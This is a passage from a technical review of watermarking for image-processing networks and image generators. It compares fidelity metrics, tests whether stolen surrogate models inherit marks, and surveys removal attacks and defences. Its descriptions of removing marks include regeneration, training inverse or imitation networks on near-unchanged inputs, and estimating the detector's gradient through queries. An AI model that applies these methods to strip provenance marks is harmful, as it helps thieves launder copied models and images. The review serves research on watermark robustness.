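Training only the last layer left the features unchanged but failed to embed the watermark. The model gave the chosen label for only 10% of the triggers on MNIST, the same as before, and 4% on CIFAR-100. The other six methods reached 100% on both.

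Among these six, MNIST accuracy varied by only 0.2 percentage points, while the feature loss varied by a factor of about 72,000. The distance the weights move is also a poor guide to feature distortion. With the penalty on weight changes, fine-tuning all layers on MNIST moved the weights by a squared distance of only 6 but gave a feature loss of 688. With the feature loss in the objective, the squared distance was 338 and the feature loss was 0.40. On CIFAR-100, the weight penalty also lowered accuracy by two to three points.

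The feature loss did not always keep the features closest to the original. On CIFAR-10, the probability loss kept them closer (0.12, against 0.87 for the feature loss). Hua and Teoh don't explain this, but it may be due to the weights they chose for the two losses. Raising either weight preserves the features better, but if it is too high, the model learns the triggers slowly or not at all. Replacing the noise triggers with abstract pictures, with or without added text, made little difference to the overall ranking.

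Marking a model by fine-tuning preserves its features but makes the watermark easier for a thief to remove by retraining. Hua and Teoh fine-tuned marked CIFAR-100 models on clean images for 50 epochs. Afterwards, a model that had been marked by fine-tuning with its last layer frozen recognised 1.2% of its triggers. A model trained from scratch with the triggers, and with its last layer fixed from the start, still recognised all of them. Its feature loss was 102, however, so by Hua and Teoh's own measure it preserved the decision boundary but not the features. They suggest this second method for owners who worry about fine-tuning.

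The fine-tuning test used the version with a frozen last layer but neither of the new losses, so it doesn't measure how long the marks with the best deep fidelity would last. Those marks did survive storing the weights at half precision and pruning 20% of the weights. Pruning half of the weights reduced accuracy to between 53% and 58% and trigger recognition to at most 23%.

Hua and Teoh also don't test their main motivation, which is that marked models should behave like the originals on unusual and adversarial inputs. They measure features only on the training data, and features that match there may still differ on other inputs.

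Their numbers don't apply to networks that output images, which have no final classification layer. The owner of a self-watermarked model could still use the idea by running the same rainy photographs through the original and marked networks and comparing the features at several layers. This would reveal changes that similar PSNR scores might hide.

### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | What it can miss |
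|---|---|---|
| How far did the pixels move? | PSNR | Where the error falls, and how coarse or fine it is |
| Did local structure survive? | SSIM | Small colour shifts |
| Would a person see the difference? | LPIPS or a model of human vision, then tests with viewers | Patterns in flat areas, flaws in faces |
| Could software tell that there is a mark? | Frequency spectra and trained detectors | Marks unlike those the detector has learned |
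| Did a generator's pictures change as a group? | FID, compared with unmarked pictures from the same model | Flaws in single pictures |
| Does the model still do its job? | Score against correct answers | Different errors at the same rate |
| Does it do the job in the same way? | Old and new outputs, internal features | Inputs that nobody tested |

PSNR remains useful for comparing watermarks at equal strength. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (2026) rescales every mark to 42 dB, a typical pixel error of 2 levels, before testing which ones a verifier can still detect. It uses PSNR rather than perceptual scores because PSNR fixes the power of the added signal.

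Scores from different kinds of watermark are harder to compare. *ALIEN* (2026), which marks pictures as a diffusion model generates them, reports 32.41 dB as the best pixel fidelity among the methods it tests. That is a typical error of 6 levels, which would be poor for a separate embedding network, but a small change early in generation can shift details of the picture without making it look worse.

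LPIPS is meant to track the differences people notice, and it can differ widely between images with similar PSNR. *Beyond Bit Matching* (2026) reports one marked image with a PSNR of 36.87 dB and an LPIPS of 0.178, and another with 37.33 dB and 0.005, where a lower LPIPS means the marked image is closer to the original. The paper also shows amplified residuals beside these scores, because some methods leave structural flaws despite a competitive PSNR.

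Researchers disagree about what counts as a low LPIPS. *HMARK* (2025) describes images with scores of 0.04 to 0.06 as perceptually indistinguishable from the originals, and *CSGuard* (2026) treats 0.14 as low. But *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) shows a considerably distorted face with a score of about 0.15, and finds that a picture of an object can look much better than a face with a similar score. People are very sensitive to small flaws in faces, so a single threshold is unlikely to work for every kind of picture.

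According to *MT-Mark*, LPIPS measures lost texture well but is less suited to the colour shifts that viewers notice. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) adds that PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all summarise an average difference, while a viewer may notice a regular pattern in a flat area or a flicker when switching between the original and watermarked images. It recommends reporting scores that model these situations, such as FLIP for switching and ColorVideoVDP for colour and display conditions. *Pixel Seal* (2025), from Meta, drops pixel-by-pixel losses from training on the grounds that they are unreliable, and trains the embedding network only against a discriminator.

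FID also works for methods such as the one in *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation*, which changes each step of generation and so produces a completely different picture. Because FID varies from run to run, *Reject and Report* (2026) averages it over several random seeds and divides each difference from the unmarked score by its standard error. Unmarked pictures scored 25.69, and the four marked sets scored between 25.60 and 25.75. The largest difference was 1.11 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

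The comparison also has to use the same model. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) generates an unmarked set of images for every method, with the same prompts and settings. Gaussian Shading, which marks the starting noise, raised FID by only 0.05% on Stable Diffusion 2.1. But *Luminark* (2026) reports that the same method nearly doubled FID on EDM2-XXL, a generator whose FID without a watermark is far lower. A good FID result for a watermark on one generator is weak evidence about how it will do on another.

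Papers also use FID in different ways. *CSGuard* reports a gap of 2.48 between marked and unmarked pictures and calls it negligible, although the largest gap in *Reject and Report* was 0.09. *HMARK* reports scores of 6.9 to 8.3, but these compare marked pictures with their originals rather than with real photographs, so a perfect score would be 0.

For marks in the starting noise, *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* avoids judging pictures at all. It defines a mark as ζ-faithful if

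KL[N(0, I) ‖ Q] ≤ ζ

where N(0, I) is the ordinary random noise and Q is the noise for a given key and message. This measures how much the mark changes what goes into the generator, whatever comes out. For Gaussian Shading, which rules out part of the starting noise, this divergence is infinite, even though its FID on Stable Diffusion 2.1 hardly moved.

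## Does the watermark survive when someone trains a copy of the model?

A thief can train a surrogate model on marked outputs without using the host model's weights. If the surrogate learns the mark along with the task, the owner can recognise the surrogate by the mark in its images. Surrogates of image-processing networks usually learn the mark, although the original design fails if the thief crops and rotates the training images. For image generators, the results depend heavily on the type of generator.

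### Why a copy should learn the mark

Zhang and colleagues made the basic argument in 2020. Let b = M(x) be the host model's clean output and δ the change that the mark makes, so that the thief receives y = b + δ. The thief trains a surrogate S to minimise

average of (S(x) − y)²

If S copies the host model perfectly but leaves out the mark, its loss is the average of δ². If it also adds δ, its loss is zero. Such a network exists, because the host model followed by a step that adds δ is one. Training should therefore push S toward reproducing the mark.

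In the 2021 version, Zhang and colleagues write that loss minimisation "theoretically guarantees" that a good surrogate learns the mark. I think this goes too far. The argument shows that the marked solution has the lowest loss, but not that training will reach it, and learning the mark reduces the loss only slightly. On their X-rays, the mark changes pixels by about 1.1 levels, while one surrogate that reproduced the mark almost every time was still off by about 17 levels. Getting the mark exactly right would lower that surrogate's squared error by less than half a percent.

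The argument also assumes that the mark is consistent, that the surrogate S has enough capacity, and that training makes S imitate its targets closely. The mark is consistent if S can predict the change δ from the input x, even though the embedding network E adapts δ to each image. Under squared error, the best output for an input is the average of its possible targets, so a mark that varies unpredictably averages out. S needs enough capacity to reproduce the combined effect of M and E. Training must also penalize S for leaving out the mark, which a loss that compares coarse features may barely do.

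### Training the extraction network on a proxy copy

A surrogate's outputs are noisier than the host model's, so an extraction network D trained on marked images only from the host model may fail to find the watermark in them. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a second training stage that simulates the theft. The owner trains a proxy copy, a U-Net with a squared-error loss, on the marked outputs, then freezes E and fine-tunes D on the host model's inputs, its unmarked outputs, its marked outputs and the proxy's outputs. D has to return the logo for the marked outputs and the proxy's outputs, and a blank for the rest. The consistency term now compares the logos extracted from both sources, so D learns to extract the same logo from each.

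To test this, they trained surrogates on 6,000 photographs from a different collection than the owner's, or on 3,000 separate X-rays. They varied the network while keeping the squared-error loss (L2), then kept the U-Net and varied the loss, trying absolute error (L1), a perceptual (feature-based) loss and an adversarial loss. The table shows the share of surrogate images from which D extracted the logo with an NCC above 0.95. The X-rays carried the IEEE logo and the derained photographs carried the flower.

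| Surrogate | X-rays, with proxy stage | X-rays, without | Rain, with proxy stage | Rain, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network, L2 | 93% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Network with 9 residual blocks, L2 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Network with 16 residual blocks, L2 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| U-Net, L2 | 100% | 0% or 27% | 100% | 0% |
| U-Net, L1 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| U-Net, L1 and adversarial | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
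| U-Net, L2 and adversarial | 100% | 44% | 99% | 0% |
| U-Net, perceptual and adversarial | 71% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The U-Net with L2 is the easiest case, because the proxy copy has the same design. Zhang and colleagues list its X-ray result without the proxy stage twice, as 0% and as 27%, and don't explain the difference. They also trained a small classifier to check the extracted pictures. In the worst case, 94% of the pictures passed with the classifier, compared with 71% with NCC. In the other cases with the proxy stage, all of them passed with the classifier.

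The NCC success rate also depends on the logo. When the flower replaced the IEEE logo on the X-rays, the rate fell to 73% for the plain network and to 83% and 89% for the two residual networks.

The second stage changes only D. The surrogates learn from the same marked images with or without that stage, so the zeros in the table evidently mean that D couldn't yet read the trace in their outputs, not that they failed to learn the mark.

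Another possible explanation is that D learned to return the logo whenever it detects artifacts common to convolutional networks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such artifacts are part of the reason training on one proxy works for other surrogates. If D relies on them, it would also implicate networks that were never trained on marked images. The most direct check would be to run D on the outputs of a deraining network trained on unmarked photographs. Their later work provides some indirect reassurance. When the thief trained the same kinds of network on cropped and rotated images, D returned no logo, even after the proxy stage. Those outputs should contain similar artifacts, so D probably responds to the mark.

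The proxy stage also complicates the comparison with older watermarks. HiDDeN, an early neural method for hiding bits, scored 0% on all four network types. But Zhang and colleagues' mark also scored 0% on all four without the proxy stage, and they don't mention using that stage for HiDDeN. The difference in scores may be due as much to how they trained the extraction networks as to the marks.

A copy can inherit the mark even without a separate embedding network. Surrogates of the self-watermarked deraining network reproduced its logo in every test image, for all the networks and losses in the table. Zhang and colleagues also recovered the logo from 99% of a surrogate's images when the surrogate had learned from their marked camera photographs or from marked outputs of the hand-designed smoothing algorithm.

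### Weak copies and second marks

To test the role of capacity, Zhang and colleagues varied the width of the plain convolutional network from 8 to 256 channels. On the X-ray task, widening the network raised its PSNR from 20.77 to 23.55 dB and the NCC success rate from 3% to 99%. They conclude that extraction fails only when the surrogate fails at removing ribs, and that the original model is still protected in that case because the surrogate is so poor.

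This fits the argument, since a network that can't learn the task has little chance of learning a much fainter pattern. But the two ends of the range are less than 3 dB apart, and the experiment covers one type of network on one task. A copy somewhere between those ends might be good enough to use and still hard to identify.

A thief can also add a second watermark to the collected outputs before training on them. With the default training, this reduced the success rate of Zhang and colleagues' NCC test to 0% for all three second marks they tried. To fix this, they trained an embedding network on ninety other logos and used it to re-mark images while D was learning. D then found the original logo in 99 to 100% of cases. They note that re-marking also hurts the thief's surrogate, but the loss was at most 0.35 dB, which is unlikely to deter anyone. The thief's own extraction network can still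 read the second mark, so it's impossible to tell from the images alone whose mark came first.

### Why cropping and rotation erase the mark

People who train image networks routinely flip, rotate, crop and resize the training images to give the network more variety to learn from. This is called data augmentation. A thief may do this without knowing that the images carry a watermark.

Suppose the mark adds +2, −2, +2, −2 to a row of four pixels, and random cropping shifts the row by one pixel half the time. At each position, the mark then adds +2 in half of the surrogate's targets and −2 in the other half. If the surrogate leaves out the mark, its squared error per pixel is always 4. If it adds the pattern in either position, the error is 0 half the time and 16 the other half, an average of 8. Adding the mark now doubles the loss, so training pushes the surrogate to leave it out.

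The thief applies the same random change T, such as a crop, to the input x and the target b + δ, where b is the picture content and δ is the logo. The surrogate therefore sees T(x) and has to produce T(b) + T(δ). It can work out T(b) from T(x) because both show the same scene, but it can't work out how T moved the logo, because the logo has no connection with the scene.

In *Robust Model Watermarking for Image Processing Networks via Structure Consistency*, the 2024 journal version of their redesign, Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested the older method against surrogates trained this way, and it scored 0% for every network and loss. Adding an augmentation layer to the owner's training didn't help, because it trains D to read a rotated mark but doesn't make the surrogate produce one. Repeating a small pattern across the whole image also scored 0%, since cropping still shifts the pattern and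 rotation still turns it.

### Tying the mark to the picture

Their solution, structure consistency, is the scheme described earlier that hides a secret colour along the picture's edges or in a portrait's eyes. In symbols, the mark now depends on the image, and approximately

δ(T(b)) = T(δ(b))

Rotating the marked picture gives the same result as marking the rotated picture. The surrogate can find the edges in T(x), so it can again predict the mark and lower its loss by including it.

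On photographs, the newer method had a PSNR of 37.86 dB, compared with 39.98 dB for the older method in the same test. Its PSNR was 44.99 dB on X-rays and 37.73 dB on a task of turning photographs of faces into pencil portraits.

In the copying test in Zhang and colleagues' 2021 preprint, the thief rotated images by up to 30 degrees in either direction, cropped them to 224 pixels and resized them to 128. The table shows how often the researchers could still read the secret colour.

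| Surrogate, trained with augmentation | Rain | X-rays | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network, L2 | 98% | 94% | 95% |
| Network with 9 residual blocks, L2 | 97% | 92% | 98% |
| Network with 16 residual blocks, L2 | 95% | 96% | 100% |
| U-Net, L2 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| U-Net, L1 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| U-Net, L1 and adversarial | 97% | 81% | 99% |
| U-Net, L2 and adversarial | 96% | 88% | 93% |
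| U-Net, perceptual only | 57% | 71% | 29% |
| U-Net, perceptual and adversarial | 97% | 62% | 13% |

The proxy stage is still essential. Without it, the success rates on derained photographs were between 0% and 2%.

The weakest results come from surrogates trained with a perceptual loss, as the assumption of close imitation would suggest. This loss compares features instead of pixels, so a surrogate can do well on it without matching a faint colour. Zhang and colleagues point out that the surrogates with the lowest portrait scores also produced bad portraits, but that doesn't explain the 57% on rain. For surrogates trained on rain without augmentation, where the perceptual loss alone gave 59%, they show that allowing an error of 20 levels per colour channel, instead of the usual 10, raises the rate to 98%. However, the secret colours then have to be further apart, which leaves room for about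 8 bits instead of 11.

Someone copying the model can weaken the watermark by adding unmarked training pairs of their own. The success rate stayed at 100% when 10% of the surrogate's training pairs were unmarked, but fell to 68% when half were. This roughly fits the argument above, because if half the targets contain the mark and the inputs don't show which, the surrogate minimises squared error by producing the mark at half strength. The rate stayed at 98% or above when half of the pairs were instead altered with noise, blur, colour changes or an artistic style.

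The watermark survived less often under two harsher attacks. In one, the thief had unmarked images without matching inputs and used a discriminator to make the surrogate's outputs resemble them. This cut the success rate to 43% and the surrogate's PSNR from 32.02 to 28.9 dB. In the other, the thief pruned 30% of the surrogate's weights, which left a success rate of 6% and a PSNR of 28.41 dB. Raising the tolerance to 25 levels brought the rate back to 86% but reduced the payload further. The attacks lowered the surrogate's PSNR by 3 to 4 dB, which may be acceptable to someone who only needs a passable model.

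### Generators trained on marked pictures

Someone can also train a new image generator on pictures from a watermarked one. The new generator learns what the pictures look like as a group, rather than imitating the old one input by input. Researchers call a watermark radioactive if it carries over to the new generator through this training.

*Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) tested several combinations and found that some marks transferred well and others disappeared completely. *SERUM* (Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2026) later got a mark to transfer where the earlier ones had failed. The table shows how often the detector found the mark in the new model's pictures, using a threshold that also flags 1% of unmarked pictures, so a result of 1% is no better than guessing.

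| Old model → new model | Mark | Detected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel diffusion → pixel diffusion | Recipe | 82% | Meintz and colleagues |
| Latent diffusion → pixel diffusion | Tree-Ring | 80% | Meintz and colleagues |
| Latent diffusion → latent diffusion | Stable Signature, PRC, Tree-Ring | 1% | Meintz and colleagues |
| Autoregressive → same autoregressive type | WIAR | 29–38% | Meintz and colleagues |
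| Stable Diffusion 2.1 → 1.4, LoRA | SERUM | 52% | Kociszewski and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 → 1.4, all weights | SERUM | 77% | Kociszewski and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 → SANA, all weights | SERUM | 97% | Kociszewski and colleagues |

Recipe uses an embedding network to mark the training pictures, while Tree-Ring and PRC alter the noise from which generation starts. In the Recipe test, the old model had learned the mark from marked pictures, so the new model was a second-generation copy. Detection fell only slightly, from 82.5% in the first generation to 82.2% in the second. But these pictures were only 32 by 32 pixels, and pixel-space models of this kind aren't practical for high-quality images.

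The argument fails for latent diffusion because training never compares pixels. An encoder first compresses each picture into a latent, and the loss is computed only on that latent. If the encoder discards the mark, reproducing it doesn't lower the new model's loss. This happened to Recipe's mark on larger pictures, where a single pass through the encoder and decoder reduced detection from 100% to 1%. The other marks survived that pass but still didn't transfer, which Meintz and colleagues attribute to adding and removing noise in latent space. Even after 800 epochs of training on one marked picture, a latent diffusion model didn't reproduce the mark.

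Autoregressive generators build a picture from a sequence of tokens, each chosen from a fixed list. Meintz and colleagues' own method, WIAR, uses the previous tokens to split this list into "green" and "red" parts, which need not be equal, and makes the green tokens more likely. The detector turns a picture back into tokens and counts the green ones. With 680 tokens and an equal split, an unmarked picture should have about 340 green tokens, and about 393 would exceed the detection threshold of four standard deviations above that. A new model of the same type trained on marked pictures learns the preference for green tokens. The mark did not transfer between the two types of autoregressive model that Meintz and colleagues tested, or from either type to latent diffusion.

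A detection rate of 29 to 38% is too low to trace a single picture reliably, but across many pictures it is strong evidence that a model was copied. Out of a hundred pictures from a copy, the detector would flag about thirty, compared with one by chance. This assumes that the 1% false-alarm rate also holds for generators that weren't trained on watermarked pictures.

SERUM mixes a fixed pattern of random noise into the starting noise of every picture and trains a detector to recognise its effect in the encoded image. Kociszewski and colleagues say they are the first to show that marked diffusion outputs are radioactive. Their claim overlooks the Tree-Ring result in the table, but their result is much more practical because the new models produce large, high-quality pictures. They don't isolate why SERUM's mark transfers when earlier marks in the starting noise did not. The trained detector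 may pick up traces that older detection methods miss, much as the proxy stage revealed marks in Zhang's surrogates.

*HMARK* gives another version of the consistency argument. It adds the same shift Δ to a diffusion model's internal features for every picture with a given message. The shift looks different in each picture, but on average it moves the whole collection:

average change in the pictures ≈ (average of B(x)) · Δ

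where B(x) describes how the features of picture x affect its pixels. A new generator that learns the collection should learn this change too. The change can be visible, for instance a slight difference in a person's age or makeup.

*HMARK* fine-tuned a pixel-space face generator on 10,000 marked pictures. The detector then classified 98.57% of pictures correctly and read 95.07% of the bits correctly. All its classification errors were false alarms. The message was only 8 bits long, but if bit errors were independent, about a third of the pictures would still have at least one wrong bit. *HMARK* also compares the generator with one fine-tuned on the same pictures without the mark, a control that would have helped with Zhang's proxy stage.

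### Kinds of copy that remain untested

Most of the evidence on large generators comes from fine-tuning existing ones. *BitMark* (2025) reports that other autoregressive models reliably reproduce its bit patterns after training on marked pictures, but it simulates full training by fine-tuning all the weights, because training from scratch costs too much. Meintz and colleagues do the same for latent diffusion. A model trained from scratch has no previously learned patterns to override, so it might learn a mark more easily, but these experiments don't test that.

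Real training sets also mix many sources. Zhang and colleagues' dilution test only goes up to half clean pairs, and the choice of loss could matter a lot beyond that point. The best guess under absolute error is the median of the possible targets, which contains no mark if more than half of them are clean. Squared error would still favor a weak mark, because its best guess is the mean.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the surrogates of image-processing models are all convolutional networks that work directly on pixels. An and colleagues identified 10 of 12 copies with ShadowMark, but it leaves ordinary outputs unmarked, so their result is little evidence about marks in the outputs. A thief today could fine-tune a latent diffusion model to remove rain, rather than train a network that works on pixels. The latent diffusion model's encoder might discard the mark before training begins,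 as such an encoder did with Recipe's mark, because the older box-free marks depend on the kind of fine detail that these encoders suppress.

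## Can the watermark be removed from the outputs, and can that be prevented?

Researchers have removed the box-free watermarks of Wu and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues from nearly every test image, often without access to the extraction network D. If a thief removes the watermark from the host model's outputs before training a surrogate on them, the surrogate doesn't learn to reproduce it. Removal therefore prevents owners from using the watermark to trace images or detect copied models. How much removal degrades the images depends partly on whether the attacker has access to the images alone, the model's interface, or D's responses. The best-developed defence for these watermarks protects only D's responses.

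### With only the images

Ordinary image processing already does a lot of damage to the watermark. *Removing Box-Free Watermarks* (An et al.) tests several attacks on both marks, each applied to deraining and to image editing with Stable Diffusion. The table gives the range over these four cases, with PSNR measured against the host model's unmarked output.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Marks removed | PSNR |
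|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression at quality 50 | Image | 100% | 26.6–29.9 dB |
| Strong noise | Image | 57–100% | 24.3–25.3 dB |
| Weaker noise | Image | 0–38% | 28.4–30.9 dB |
| Regeneration with an autoencoder | Image | 97–100% | 31.2–32.9 dB |
| Regeneration with a diffusion model | Image | 100% | 21.4–22.7 dB |
| WEvade-B-Q, which adjusts one image at a time | Many replies from D | 14–53% | 31.0–43.1 dB |
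| Inverse of the embedding network | Model's interface | 100% | 31.4–34.0 dB |
| Imitation of the embedding network | Model's interface | 100% | 32.1–34.7 dB |

"Removed" here means that the extracted logo no longer scores above 0.96 in NCC, so a smudged logo that a person would still recognise counts as removed.

In their 2024 removal study, An and colleagues could read Wu's mark from every image compressed at JPEG quality 80 or above, but they couldn't read Zhang's from any image, even at quality 90. They suggest that Zhang's method is fragile because its designers intended it for medical images, which people normally avoid distorting. Wu's mark may be more robust than it appeared in these tests, because An and colleagues left out the noisy training images that the original method used.

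### Regenerating the picture

A regeneration attack adds noise to the marked image y and lets a generative model G rebuild it. *Hide&Seek* (2026) writes this as

cleaned image = G(y + noise)

The noise hides the faintest details, and G fills them in from what it has learned about pictures in general, so it is unlikely to restore a particular faint pattern such as the watermark. The attacker needs neither D nor the host model, so limiting access to them does not prevent the attack. According to *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (2026), Zhao and colleagues proved in 2024 that attacks of this kind can remove invisible pixel-level marks.

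The autoencoder in the table compresses and rebuilds the picture, with a typical error of about 6 levels per pixel. The diffusion model changes pixels by about 20 levels, which might be acceptable in a landscape, but any invented detail could make an X-ray useless.

Newer attacks are designed to preserve more of the original image. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) describes CtrlRegen+, which uses the image's content and layout to guide regeneration. SADRE, discussed in *Disentangle and Drop* (2026), adapts the amount of noise to the more noticeable parts of the image. *Disentangle and Drop* first splits the image into a part that carries the content and a residual, then suppresses the residual before regeneration. Another attack, UnMarker, disrupts the image's frequencies without feedback from a detector. Its rationale, as reported in *Exploring Weaknesses of Generative Image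 Watermarks against Latent Frequency Masking* (2026), is that any robust mark has to be somewhere in the frequency spectrum.

Regeneration doesn't always hide theft. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* argues that a cleaned image can still contain forensic traces of the removal. Such traces might raise suspicion, but they don't identify the owner. *Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content* (2026) uses similarity instead of a hidden mark to link a picture to its author's generation parameters. In tests on two versions of Stable Diffusion, regeneration never broke that link, at a threshold that an unrelated picture should pass with probability 2⁻⁵⁰. This method suits someone who generated a picture and kept the parameters, but it doesn't help the owner of a deraining network recognise a surrogate.

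### Practising on a home-made watermark

An attacker who knows the host model's task can also build a practice system, with its own embedding and extraction networks, and train a remover against it. The 2024 study tested whether such removers work on the real watermarks. The table compares them with a remover trained on the real D's outputs.

| Remover trained on | Wu's mark | Zhang's mark |
|---|---|---|
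| Replies from the real D | 100%, 41.8 dB | 100%, 34.8 dB |
| Practice systems that read marks with CEILNet | 100%, 27.1–31.5 dB | 100%, 28.3–35.0 dB |
| Practice systems that read marks with Wu's design | 4–98%, 30.1–41.1 dB | 24–100%, 10.1–32.5 dB |

The best practice remover did slightly less damage to Zhang's images than the one trained with the real D. For Wu's mark, access to D improved image quality by more than 10 dB. Matching the victim's design didn't help. Practice systems with Wu's type of extraction network were the worst at removing Wu's mark. An attacker without D cannot check which remover has worked, but all three practice systems that used CEILNet removed both marks every time.

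These rates use a different test from the one in *Removing Box-Free Watermarks*. D's output has to match a blank white picture with an NCC above 0.96, which a black-and-white result can reach with up to 8% of its pixels still black. An and colleagues mention leftover spots in the pictures extracted from Wu's system.

The practice removers also weakened a method that has no embedding network and recognises a GAN's pictures with the discriminator from the GAN's training. Its AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell from 0.99 to between 0.60 and 0.96.

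### Why a consistent mark gives itself away

A surrogate can learn a mark only if the mark is predictable, and that predictability also lets an attacker learn the mark and subtract it. Suppose a system adds the same pattern of +2 and −2 levels to every picture, while the pictures vary by about 50 levels at each pixel. Averaging 10,000 unrelated pictures reduces that variation to about 0.5 levels, so the pattern stands out. Abud and colleagues include this kind of attack in their benchmark.

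Zhang's embedding network E adapts the mark to each picture, which makes plain averaging less effective. But E follows a fixed rule, which another network can learn from examples. The host model seems to prevent this, because the customer's input passes through it before reaching E and the customer never sees the unmarked output b.

An and colleagues get around the host model with inputs that it leaves almost unchanged. A deraining network has nothing to remove from a dry photograph, so its marked output differs from the photograph mainly by the mark. With enough such pairs, an attacker can train a network to undo E, or a network S to imitate it. The imitation gives the better pictures. For an ordinary input x with the marked output y, it estimates the clean output as

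b̂ = y − (S(x) − x)

The bracketed term is the mark that S would add to x. Say a rainy pixel has the value 150, the host model corrects it to 120, and E raises it to 122. If S turns 150 into 152, the estimated mark is 2 and the attacker recovers 120.

The formula assumes that E would mark the rainy picture x in nearly the same way as the dry picture b. An and colleagues found correlations of 0.64 to 0.92 between the two marks, which moderately supports this assumption. The PSNR of 34 to 37 dB that they also cite is weak evidence, because any two faint patterns are close in absolute terms. Two unrelated patterns of 3.3 levels, the typical size of Zhang's later mark on derained photographs, would have a PSNR of about 34.7 dB.

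Both attacks removed every mark in all four cases. The highest PSNR was 34.69 dB, for the imitation attack on Zhang's mark in deraining, which corresponds to a typical error of 4.7 levels. This is larger than the error Zhang and colleagues report for their marked images. The cleaned picture is therefore probably no closer to the true clean picture than the marked one was, but its errors no longer encode the mark.

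The paper describes these attacks as substantially better than earlier ones, but their advantage over regeneration with an autoencoder, which needs no queries, is small. The imitation attack gained 2.0 dB over it at best and 0.06 dB at worst.

The attacks had to bypass the host model to succeed. When An and colleagues instead trained the attacking networks on ordinary inputs and their marked outputs, the inverse network removed the watermark but badly damaged the images. The imitation attack left the watermark in place and brought back parts of the unprocessed input.

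As a defence, An and colleagues propose that the service compare each input with the host model's output. If the two are nearly identical, the service returns the input unmarked, with a warning. An honest customer loses little, since the host model barely changed the input. They don't report a test of this screener, and the right threshold is not obvious. For the image generator, they used pictures in which the model could edit only a small patch, and people normally use such tools that way too.

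### What the extraction network's replies reveal

A public verification service lets anyone check an image, including someone who is trying to remove its mark. In the 2024 study, the attacker trains a removal network R to minimise

loss = (R(y) − y)² + (D(R(y)) − m₀)²

where m₀ is the blank picture. The first term keeps the image intact, and the second rewards R when D stops finding the mark. Training R requires D's gradient, which the attacker can estimate by changing an image slightly and observing how the reply changes.

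The study also derives the gradient exactly for networks that use only ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero. That derivation treats the network as a single chain of multiplications, but each output of a real extraction network depends on many pixels, so the derivation doesn't apply directly. The experiments test only the estimated gradient.

An and colleagues say that estimating a single gradient can take hundreds of queries. They trained for 100 passes over 6,000 images, so at 200 queries per image in each pass, an attacker would need 120 million queries. A service could notice or limit that many, although more efficient estimation methods exist.

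Keeping D private is becoming less realistic. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) notes that Google already lets the public check images for SynthID marks and has announced an interface for automated checks. An open-source project also approximates the SynthID detector.

Lee and Chang attack watermarks in a diffusion model's starting noise, where each number's sign can carry part of a code. An attacker who knows this can flip the signs of the numbers nearest zero with very small changes. An earlier defence hid the relevant directions with a secret rotation, but it used the same rotation for every image. Lee and Chang show that an attacker can reconstruct the rotation from a batch of detector responses and then reuse it against every later image.

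Their remedy combines the long-term secret with a fresh transformation for each image. They prove that no efficient attacker does noticeably better than someone who adds plain random noise √2 times as large, and that this factor cannot be lowered. The theorem therefore offers no protection if plain noise of that size destroys the mark. It also assumes standard cryptographic tools, and it measures the change in the starting noise rather than in pixels. It covers only attackers who submit all their queries together, before receiving the image to be cleaned, not those who choose each query after seeing the last reply. The scheme withstood the regeneration attacks in their tests, but it needs a diffusion model and wouldn't work for a network that removes rain from images.

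### Decoder gradient shields

For marks that D reads as a logo, An and colleagues proposed a different protection in 2025. A decoder gradient shield alters D's replies so slightly that honest users still see the right logo, while an attacker who trains on them goes the wrong way. Let Z be D's true output and m the owner's mark. If the NCC between them is above 0.96, the service returns

Z* = m − P(Z − m)

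and otherwise it returns Z unchanged. P is a grid of numbers that, in the simplest version, holds small positive values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

At one pixel, for example, the mark might be 0.5 and the blank 1. As the removal network begins to succeed, Z rises to 0.52. With P = 0.1, the reply is 0.498, which is further from the blank than 0.5. This increases the attacker's training loss, so training reverses the progress.

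An attacker who suspects this could flip the gradient's sign. Unequal values in P make the flipped gradient point in a somewhat wrong direction, and very small values make it too weak for training to make much progress. In the 2025 tests, the shield resisted sign flipping only when the values were below about 10⁻⁶. At that size, a service that returns ordinary 8-bit pictures would lose the change in rounding and send the stored logo every time. An and colleagues acknowledge that setting P to zero, which has the same effect, is a reasonable defence to some extent.

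The extended version, which An and colleagues published in January 2026, adds two shields that don't rely on a formula an attacker might invert. One makes a small random change η to the image before D reads it, and the other makes such a change inside D. Both choose η so that

∇loss · η = 0

where ∇loss is the gradient of the attacker's removal loss. To a first approximation, the change then leaves the loss as it was but disturbs the gradient that reaches the attacker.

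The derivations prove less than the word "provable" in the titles may suggest. For the first shield, the derivation shows that the altered gradient points more than 90 degrees away from the true one if Z and the reply are both close to m. This holds at D's output, but when the values in P are unequal, backpropagation through D's layers to the image can change the angle. For the other two shields, the derivation assumes a small η and shows that an interfering term remains in the gradient, but it sets no lower limit on that term's size. The evidence that the interference is large enough to stop the training comes from experiments.

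In those experiments, the attacker received D's gradients directly rather than estimating them. Without a shield, the removal network erased the marks and left images with a PSNR of 38.0 dB for deraining and 29.6 dB for image generation. With any of the shields, D could still read the mark in 100% of the attacked images on both tasks. The 2025 version reported the same 100% rate for deraining and style transfer, except that the rate for style transfer fell to 58% when the attacker added noise as strong as the reply.

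The first shield takes about 0.1 milliseconds per reply, and the others take 33 to 71. An and colleagues also tried to reconstruct Z from the altered reply by assuming that every diagonal value in P is 1. This failed, but they leave open whether a better estimate would succeed.

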